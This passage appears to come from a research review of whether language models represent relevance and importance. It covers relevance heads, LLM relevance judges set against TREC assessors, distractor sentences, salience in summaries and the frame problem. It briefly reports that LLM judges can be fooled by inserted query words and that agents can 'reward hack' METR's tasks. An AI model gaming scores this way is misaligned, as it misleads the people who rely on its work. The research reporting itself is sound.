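The large effect at the document is weak evidence about how the model judges relevance. The document comes before the query, and a token can't receive information from later tokens, so the document's vectors can't depend on the query. Restoring them in the first layer mostly gives the model back the relevant document.

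The model can first compare the two texts at the query tokens. A few attention heads in layers 8 and 10 seem to make this comparison. Patching only their attention from the query to the document had much the same effect as patching their whole output. But none of these heads has much influence alone, so the comparison probably involves many components.

Two heads stood out at the last token. One, in the final layer, directly raises the score of "yes" or "no", so it produces the reply and probably doesn't assess the document.

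To find out whether the model uses the same components for both prompts, Liu and colleagues ranked the layers by their effect under each prompt and measured how much the rankings overlapped, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For attention, the overlap was above 0.5 everywhere except at the documents. For MLPs, it was close to 0.8 at the last token and lower elsewhere. The researchers infer a universal mechanism for assessing relevance. But both prompts asked for "yes" or "no", which may account for some of the overlap. In a pilot test that asked for "document A" or "document B", the early layers behaved as before, but the late layers differed considerably at the last token.

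The team then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with average values. The table gives F1 scores for the verdicts, where guessing scores about 0.5. The last column shows how well the model reorders search results using single-document verdicts, where 1 is ideal.

| Disabled heads | One document | Two documents | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 80 random heads | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
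| Top 20 at the document | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Top 20 at the query | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Top 20 at the instruction | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Top 20 at the last token | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| All four groups | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

With the four groups of heads disabled, less than a tenth of the model's total, its verdicts are no better than guesses, and the reordered results are no better than the original BM25 ranking. Disabling the heads at the last token does the most damage, but the model may need those heads to produce "yes" in answer to any yes-no question. Disabling the same heads and asking whether the document is in French would show how many of them are specific to relevance.

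The experiment also does not show whether predicting text is enough to produce this ability, because the model had been through post-training and may have practised similar tasks. BM25 picked the irrelevant documents because they shared words with the query, so the model had to distinguish answers from text that only resembled them. The results may not carry over to irrelevant text on an entirely different subject. Some of the documents treated as irrelevant may also have answered the query.

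### Agreement with human assessors

The US standards institute NIST runs TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems in which human assessors grade documents for relevance. Researchers usually compare a model's grades with theirs using Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on TREC passages from 2019 and 2020. On the 2019 set, Qwen 3 8B agreed with TREC's assessors on 73.3% of passages when the only labels were "relevant" and "not relevant". Given how often each side used each label, they would have agreed on about 53.8% by chance, so κ is about 0.42. All four models rated passages too high more often than too low.

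| Model (2019 passages) | Too high | Too low | κ, two labels | κ, four labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.8% | 3.7% | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.8% | 11.1% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.5% | 7.5% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20.6% | 6.1% | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The models' confidence did not help identify their errors. With two labels, every model was on average more than 95% confident in both its wrong and its right verdicts. When the models had to choose the better of two passages, they chose a different passage in 24–45% of cases after the researchers swapped the order. When a model's choice stayed the same, it was right 85–93% of the time.

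UMBRELA, a widely used method of prompting a language model for relevance grades, does somewhat better. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) reports a κ of 0.42 to 0.50 for it over five years of TREC passages. In the 2024 study, it too was more lenient than the human assessors. *NormasTCU* (2026) found the same leniency on Brazilian legal texts.

Older models were sometimes too strict. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), GPT-3.5 agreed with the assessors on 90% of the irrelevant documents but only 50% of the relevant ones. Leniency therefore varies, and it may depend on the prompt and the documents as well as the model.

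A more serious criticism is that models reward shared words. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) reports that models were more likely to label even a string of random words as relevant if it contained the query. Yu and colleagues tried to separate words from meaning by adding one sentence to the start of irrelevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", they used three kinds of sentence:

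- An answer without the query's words, about "orange cyprinids" that keep getting bigger
- A sentence that only mentions "goldfish" and "grow" as examples of words
- The query itself

Adding the answer usually raised a passage to one of the two middle grades. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models give too little weight to meaning when the words don't match, but a passage with one useful sentence and a lot of unrelated text may not deserve the top grade. The other two results are clearer. Adding the word list raised the grades given by some models, though Qwen still mostly gave the lowest. Adding the bare query, which answers nothing, led Gemma to give most of the passages the top grade. Mistral and Qwen did so less often. The models therefore respond to both meaning and shared words, in proportions that vary by model.

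Despite these errors, model verdicts can rank search systems well, partly because inflating every system's score equally leaves their order unchanged. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared human assessors with a group of models that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two overall rankings of systems were close, with the same two systems at the top, but agreement was weaker on individual queries.

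Model judges aren't always equally generous to all search systems. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), they clearly favoured systems built on language models. A high correlation between model and human rankings of systems is therefore weak evidence that a model assesses relevance as people do.

### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Judging relevance when asked is a different skill from ignoring irrelevant text while answering. Shi and colleagues tested the latter in 2023 by adding irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems. The added sentences often led models to make errors, according to *GSM-SEM* (2026). In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-NoOp, a set of problems with added clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. They reported that accuracy fell by up to 65% and argued that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning.

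Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't release GSM-NoOp, so *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) uses a new version with several controls. Suppose the problem is "A baker makes 40 rolls and sells 25. How many are left?" The table shows how each kind of added clause changed accuracy, in percentage points, when the models wrote out their reasoning. The example clauses are invented.

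| Added clause | Example | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, without a number | "Some of the rolls are on a tray" | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Neutral, with a number | "The bakery is at 6 Mill Lane" | −5.2 | −7.6 | −2.1 |
| Plausible distractor | "6 of the rolls have seeds" | −17.1 | −30.3 | −15.6 |
| One more step to solve | "6 of the remaining rolls burn" | −3.8 | −9.8 | −4.0 |

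The models handled an extra step better than an irrelevant clause. Length doesn't explain this, because the neutral clauses were about as long as the distractors. School problems rarely contain unnecessary numbers, so training on them may lead a model to treat the seeds as relevant.

Qu and Gomes then looked for the source of the error in Llama. For problems that the model solved with a neutral clause but not with a distractor, they replaced the vectors from the distractor version with those from the neutral version. Up to layer 22 of 80, this fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36 it hardly helped, so the model had apparently selected the wrong operations between those layers.

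In these layers, 163 heads that read the distractor promoted the opening word of the sentence in which the model first used the irrelevant number, and 134 opposed it. Doubling the output of the opposing heads corrected 51% of the errors, compared with 19% for a similar number of random heads elsewhere. The opposing heads therefore seem to counteract the distractor, but too weakly to prevent these errors. This interpretation is uncertain, because doubling the output of the promoting heads also corrected 33% of the errors. Both groups were also necessary for solving ordinary problems.

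### Distraction in recent models

Irrelevant details can mislead larger and newer models too. *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that such details in Bangla school problems misled Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. In *EXCISE* (2026), Hong, Son and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to medical exam questions. In one example, the sentence "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers" changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer from smudge cells to teardrop cells.

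Nine open models lost 19 to 32 percentage points on these questions. The two reasoning models among them, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, still lost about 20 points on average. The test exaggerates the everyday risk, because the team generated many distractors for each question and kept the one that most misled another model. The same nine models lost 7 to 13 points on an older set of medical distractors.

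These open models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested commercial models by changing the format of competition problems rather than adding irrelevant sentences. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Robustness to format changes may not imply robustness to irrelevant sentences, but the differences between these models show that one can't assume robustness from a model's general ability.

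*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence from the same field as the question disturbed models more than evidence from a completely different field.

### Recognising a distractor and following it anyway

*The Distracting Effect* (2025) measures how much an irrelevant passage distracts a model by the probability that the model answers when it should decline. This treats recognising irrelevance and resisting it as the same ability, but a model can recognise that something is irrelevant and still use it. In the parrot example, Llama called the parrot a red herring in its written reasoning, then used it as a clue and gave the wrong answer.

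Hong and colleagues compared several remedies. The table shows the change in accuracy on their distractor questions, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Meerkat 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore irrelevant text | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Have it identify irrelevant text, then reason | −0.7 | −4.7 | −5.5 |
| Have it rewrite the case without irrelevant text, then answer | +15.0 | +2.8 | +8.1 |
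| Block attention to a suspect sentence | +16.7 | +22.8 | +21.4 |

The second row shows results relative to reasoning without this step. Rewriting helped when the new version left out the distractor, but gained at most 0.9 points when the distractor stayed in. Removing a sentence evidently works better than labelling it. The second row doesn't show how often a model labelled the distractor correctly and followed it anyway, since the model may sometimes have failed to identify the distractor.

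One likely reason a correct label isn't enough is that the model computes the vectors at each position only once, from left to right. In these questions the distractor came just before the final question, so the vectors for the question and the answer options could already contain information from it. If the model later writes "red herring", those vectors stay the same, and the remark adds another mention of the parrot.

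Models also tend to repeat what they have just read. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "Greece is located in" after sentences such as "Bananas are yellow". Words from the irrelevant sentence became 10 to 100 times more probable as the next word, though their probability usually started below 0.1%. Even a single random word produced this effect, so it does not require the model to misjudge relevance.

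Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues studied why an unrelated sentence in the context weakens the right answer in *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026). In one example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score of "Berlin" by 1.1. If the other scores stayed the same, this would cut the odds of "Berlin" to about a third. Across five base models, the MLPs still added the facts associated with the subject to its representation. The attention heads that read an answer from the context when it contains one paid little attention to the unrelated sentence.

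Other heads caused part of the problem. When the irrelevant sentence was present, these heads shifted some of their attention from the question to that sentence. Because attention weights sum to 1, the question then contributed less to their output, which reduced the support for "Berlin". Preventing about ten such heads from reading the added text recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors on four tasks. A model can thus have heads that select by relevance and still be distracted, because nothing makes its other heads use that selection.

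Disabling attention heads is a crude remedy, however. When Hong and colleagues masked heads associated with distraction, four models avoided the option the added sentence suggested. Accuracy rose from 40.8% to 58.8% when the sentence suggested a wrong answer, but fell from 78.5% to 32.9% when it suggested the right one. Blocking attention to the sentence gave about 65% in both cases, close to the accuracy without the sentence.

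Hong and colleagues also looked for a sign of irrelevance in the models' vectors. They ran the models on each sentence alone and on the rest of the case alone, then measured how similar the two resulting vectors were. When a distractor had changed an answer from right to wrong, it was the sentence least similar to the rest of the case 78–93% of the time, compared with about 15% by chance.

This shows that the vectors contain information that could help exclude the distractor. But the researchers made the comparison themselves, using separate runs, so the model may never make it while answering. The comparison also leaves out the exam question, so it measures whether a sentence fits the case, not whether it is relevant to the question. A relative's medical history can fit the case well and still be irrelevant, and their method missed such sentences more often.

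Llama relies on information about relevance when it judges a document, but the same kind of information may have little influence when it answers a medical question. To test this directly, researchers could find a direction that separates relevant from irrelevant sentences when the model judges documents, then push a distractor's vectors towards "irrelevant" while the model answers an ordinary question. If the distractor lost its influence and useful sentences kept theirs, the model would have a relevance signal it can use in both tasks.

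## Whether models represent importance

Someone who takes a heart medicine asks what has changed in the new edition of its leaflet. The manufacturer has moved to a new address and halved the maximum dose. Both facts answer the question equally well, so they are equally relevant, but only the second matters much to the person asking.

A fact can also be important even if it hardly changes the answer to a question, because importance depends on what someone stands to gain or lose. Learning that a mushroom has a 1% chance of being deadly barely changes the probability that it is edible, but is a good reason not to eat it.

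### What the loss leaves out

The cross-entropy loss has no term for importance, because it gives every token in the training text the same weight. Suppose one text contains "The maximum dose is 5 mg" and another contains "She was glad to see him". A model makes these predictions:

| | Token in the text | Model's favourite | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | "5": 0.2 | "50": 0.7 | −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 |
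| Synonym | "glad": 0.2 | "happy": 0.7 | −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 |

In both cases, training changes the scores by the same amounts, and raising the right token's probability to 0.6 reduces the loss by 1.10. But a nurse who followed the first prediction would give ten times the maximum dose, while a reader would hardly notice the second.

The loss also doesn't depend on how far off a wrong number is. In an example from *From Pixels to Feelings* (2025), the right digit is 2, and predicting 1 is penalised as much as predicting 9. This suits most of the vocabulary, because tokens with neighbouring ID numbers can have unrelated meanings, as *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) points out. For numbers, *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) adds a term to the loss that shrinks as the prediction gets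 closer to the right value. This term measures distance rather than importance, so it would penalise "50" instead of "5" just as much in a page number as in a dose.

The loss favours whatever occurs often. If the choice between "glad" and "happy" comes up a thousand times as often as a drug's dose, the same improvement in predicting it reduces the total loss a thousand times as much. Engineers can adjust this by choosing which documents to include or repeat, but that is a crude way to make training reflect what matters.

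### How importance can enter anyway

Writers choose what to mention and usually write more about what matters to them. Texts about a medicine may repeat the maximum dose, warn against exceeding it and describe what happened to people who did. Training weights each token equally, but more tokens are about the dose than about the manufacturer's address.

Summaries provide a more direct signal of importance. When a long article reaches "In summary", the next sentences usually contain what the author considers most important. A model that can identify those points will predict the summary better, so importance can be a useful hidden variable, just as a writer's opinions can.

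What people write about is only a rough guide to importance, though. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1984) observes that making a midnight snack depends on countless banal facts, such as the fact that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives. People rely on this fact when they make a sandwich, but hardly anyone would think to write it down.

Post-training can correct a model more strongly for errors that would do more harm. A rater who compares whole answers can mark one down heavily for a wrong dose and only slightly for a clumsy synonym, but only if the rater notices the error.

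### What models keep in a short summary

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes et al., 2025) studies what models treat as important by having them write shorter and shorter summaries. It assumes that a model with less space leaves out the least important information first.

The researchers gave 13 models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o, four kinds of text: 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 reviews of related work from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts. People rarely summarise the middle sections of papers, so the models had probably seen few such summaries. Each model wrote summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words.

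To measure what a summary kept, the researchers had GPT-4o propose questions that each kind of text usually answers, such as which condition a trial treated. They grouped similar questions, which left 10 to 21 for each kind. Another model answered each question from the full text and split the answer into claims. The question's score was the share of those claims that the summary supported. If an answer has five claims, the question scores 0.2 for a 10-word summary that supports one of them and 0.8 for a 100-word summary that supports four.

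The models had a clear order of priority. In summaries of clinical trials, even 10-word summaries usually covered the focus of the study and the condition, while the study design and statistical significance mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26% of the abstracts mentioned side effects, but the summaries of those abstracts covered them consistently, so the models weren't simply keeping whatever is most common in such texts.

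When a model summarised the same text five times, it made similar choices. Agreement on individual claims, measured by Krippendorff's α (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was about 0.80 for clinical trials and 0.75 for the other texts. Different models also had broadly similar priorities. Models from the same family didn't consistently agree more with each other than with other models.

Trienes and colleagues then asked the models to rate the importance of each question directly, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eighteen people with expertise in the four fields did the same. The table shows the correlations between the resulting rankings, averaged over the four kinds of text. The last column is a random baseline.

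| Rankings compared | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, repeated runs | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Ratings, repeated runs | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Ratings and summaries | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Ratings and experts | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Summaries and experts | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The researchers conclude that models have a consistent sense of importance that they can't report reliably when asked. But random summaries also ranked the questions almost identically each time, which weakens the first row as evidence of consistency. Their rankings probably matched because the scores are averages over many documents and a 200-word summary of a 290-word abstract keeps most of it. The agreement on individual claims is better evidence.

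The models' summaries also had little in common with the experts' ratings. GPT-4o's summaries were barely closer to those ratings than the random baseline was. Its direct ratings were much closer, so its judgement of what matters seems to have had limited influence on what it wrote, just as models can call a sentence irrelevant and still follow it.

But the experts often disagreed with each other. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for clinical trials, but only 0.26 for related work and 0.16 for astrophysics. They also rated questions without writing summaries, and might have chosen differently if they had.

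Two examples suggest that how important a question is depends on the reader. All three physicians gave the question about significant statistical results the top rating of 5, but it scored 2.5 in the models' summaries when converted to the same scale. In astrophysics, the broader context of a study scored 4.6 in the summaries, while the experts rated it 2.4. Two of the five experts gave it the lowest rating because specialists would already know the context. The models may have been writing for a general reader. A follow-up study could specify the reader and test whether the summaries change.

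### A small set of selected concepts

The salience study measures only what models write. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for the concepts it is ready to put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they found a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to write that token, immediately or later. They averaged across 1,000 prompts to find directions that work in general.

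Only a few of these directions are strongly active at a time, and most of what the model represents lies outside them. When the researchers suppressed these directions, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. They compare this set of directions to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, which makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes at once.

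Post-training changed which concepts the model selected. Words connected with empathy or safety concerns appeared while the post-trained model was still reading the user's message. The selection can also affect behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruptions, and removing the new concepts from the workspace largely undid the improvement.

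This is evidence that models select some contents over others and use them, but not that they select by importance. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the selected words included "halfway", which helps keep track of the task but matters little to anyone. To test for importance, researchers could keep the question about the leaflet the same and change who is asking. If models select by importance, they should select the new dose for a patient and the new address for a courier with a parcel for the manufacturer.

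### The frame problem

According to an older argument, computers can't determine what matters at all. It began with a technical difficulty that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted to represent actions in formal logic, so that a program could work out what happens when someone paints a box blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can have one rule that painting changes an object's colour and another that moving changes its position. But it can't deduce from these rules that the box is still blue in the garden, because it has no rule that moving leaves colour unchanged.

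One can add a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, this takes almost 100,000 rules. Logicians later found ways to state a general default that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the technical problem is now more or less solved.

Philosophers took up a broader problem. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) describes it as explaining how a physical system can be sensitive to context-dependent relevance. Dennett illustrates it with three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. This robot proves that moving the wagon won't change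 the colour of the walls. It is starting on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn when the bomb goes off. The third robot can tell relevant side effects from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room listing thousands of things to ignore until the bomb explodes.

A list of what is relevant in each context doesn't solve the problem either. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup can now hold tea. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. The robot has to know which context it is in. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that it can recognise the context only from relevant features, and that their relevance depends on a broader context, which leads to a regress.

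Much of the problem's difficulty comes from assuming that a mind stores facts as separate sentences and reasons from one to the next, although some philosophers think the problem also arises for neural networks. A language model performs the same series of operations for every token, however many facts its parameters contain, rather than checking those facts one by one, so it won't get stuck like the third robot. But it can still make the first robot's mistake. *ProRAC* (2025) reports that language models sometimes lose track of the state of objects or overlook the indirect effects of an action.

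*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tested 13 models with a prompt that listed ten facts about a city, such as a building that could collapse and mimosas in bloom. The models had to say which facts affected the route to the library. Several commercial models consistently scored well. This is weak evidence, because the study used a single scenario and scoring criteria designed for the purpose. The prompt had also already reduced a whole city to ten facts, which Dreyfus considered the hard part.

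### Having something at stake

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make the strongest version of the sceptical argument. They use "relevance" for what matters to a living being in view of its goals, which is closer to what we have called importance. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Living beings face a "large world", in which indefinitely many features of a situation could matter. An algorithm works in a "small world", where the possible problems are defined in advance.
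2. The things that matter in different situations have no property in common, so no general rule can identify them. Choosing the right rule for each situation would require another rule, and so on.
3. A feature of a situation matters to a being only because it helps or hinders the being's goals.
4. Only a being that has to keep itself alive has goals of its own. A machine's goals come from outside.
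5. An algorithm can therefore imitate the ability to realise what matters, but can't have it.

The second step draws on a 2012 paper by John Vervaeke, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards, which compares relevance to evolutionary fitness. No feature is relevant in every situation, just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment.

That seems right, but it doesn't follow that a network can't learn to recognise what matters. People recognise jokes without a rule that covers them all, and the regress stops if training or evolution has produced a system that responds suitably without consulting a further rule. Jaeger and colleagues reply that machine learning still works within a framework that programmers provide, even if indirectly. They also appeal to Gödel's proof that any sufficiently complex formal system leaves some truths unproved, and ask why we should expect to formalise the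 world completely if we can't do so for mathematics. This is only an analogy, and an incomplete system can still prove a great deal. Since they accept that algorithms can imitate part of the process, their argument doesn't establish how good the imitation can become.

The third and fourth steps concern what matters to the system itself. Even if nothing matters to a language model, it could represent what matters to someone else. A male pharmacist can know which side effects matter most during pregnancy although he will never be pregnant. A sceptic could answer that he understands this only because he has a body and interests of his own, but the five steps don't establish that additional claim.

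A language model could learn what matters to people from writers who had something at stake. Someone who survived an overdose and wrote a warning about it cared about the dose, and that concern affected what they wrote. This resembles the argument that a model can refer to Aristotle because it learned his name from people who could refer to him. Learning this way works best for familiar concerns. A model has less evidence about what matters in unusual circumstances, and what mattered to most writers may not matter to the person asking.

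### Agents that work on long tasks

If models couldn't pick out what matters to a goal, we would expect them to fail at long tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, measures how well AI agents (models with access to tools) do on over a hundred software tasks. METR times human experts on most of these tasks, then estimates each agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the agent has an even chance of completing. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

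These tasks can't easily be divided into independent parts. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent has to find the few useful lines among many files and error messages, and it would never finish if it tried to list everything irrelevant. Success on such tasks is good evidence that a program can often select what matters to a given goal. Sceptics have a harder time explaining it than success on Oka's test, because nobody has narrowed the choice to ten facts.

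But METR's tasks are still fairly small worlds, because they are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score the results. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR assessed their work as a whole. Real jobs also depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, which is often how an employee learns what colleagues care about. Even within the suite, GPT-5 had uneven results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

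A high score may also reflect the wrong priorities. METR checks for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets a good score without doing the task as intended. Such an agent may be very good at working out what the scoring program rewards while neglecting what matters to the person who set the task.

The agents' success is weak evidence about whether predicting text is enough to produce this ability. They had extensive post-training, which can directly reward a model for completing tasks, and they rely on software that gives them tools and manages their work. To separate these influences, researchers would have to compare base and post-trained versions of the same model on a task that both can do, such as continuing an article with a summary for a named reader.

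These results also don't refute the claim that only living beings have goals of their own. METR gives every agent a goal and a standard of success, so its tests can't show what an agent would treat as important if nobody had told it what to achieve.
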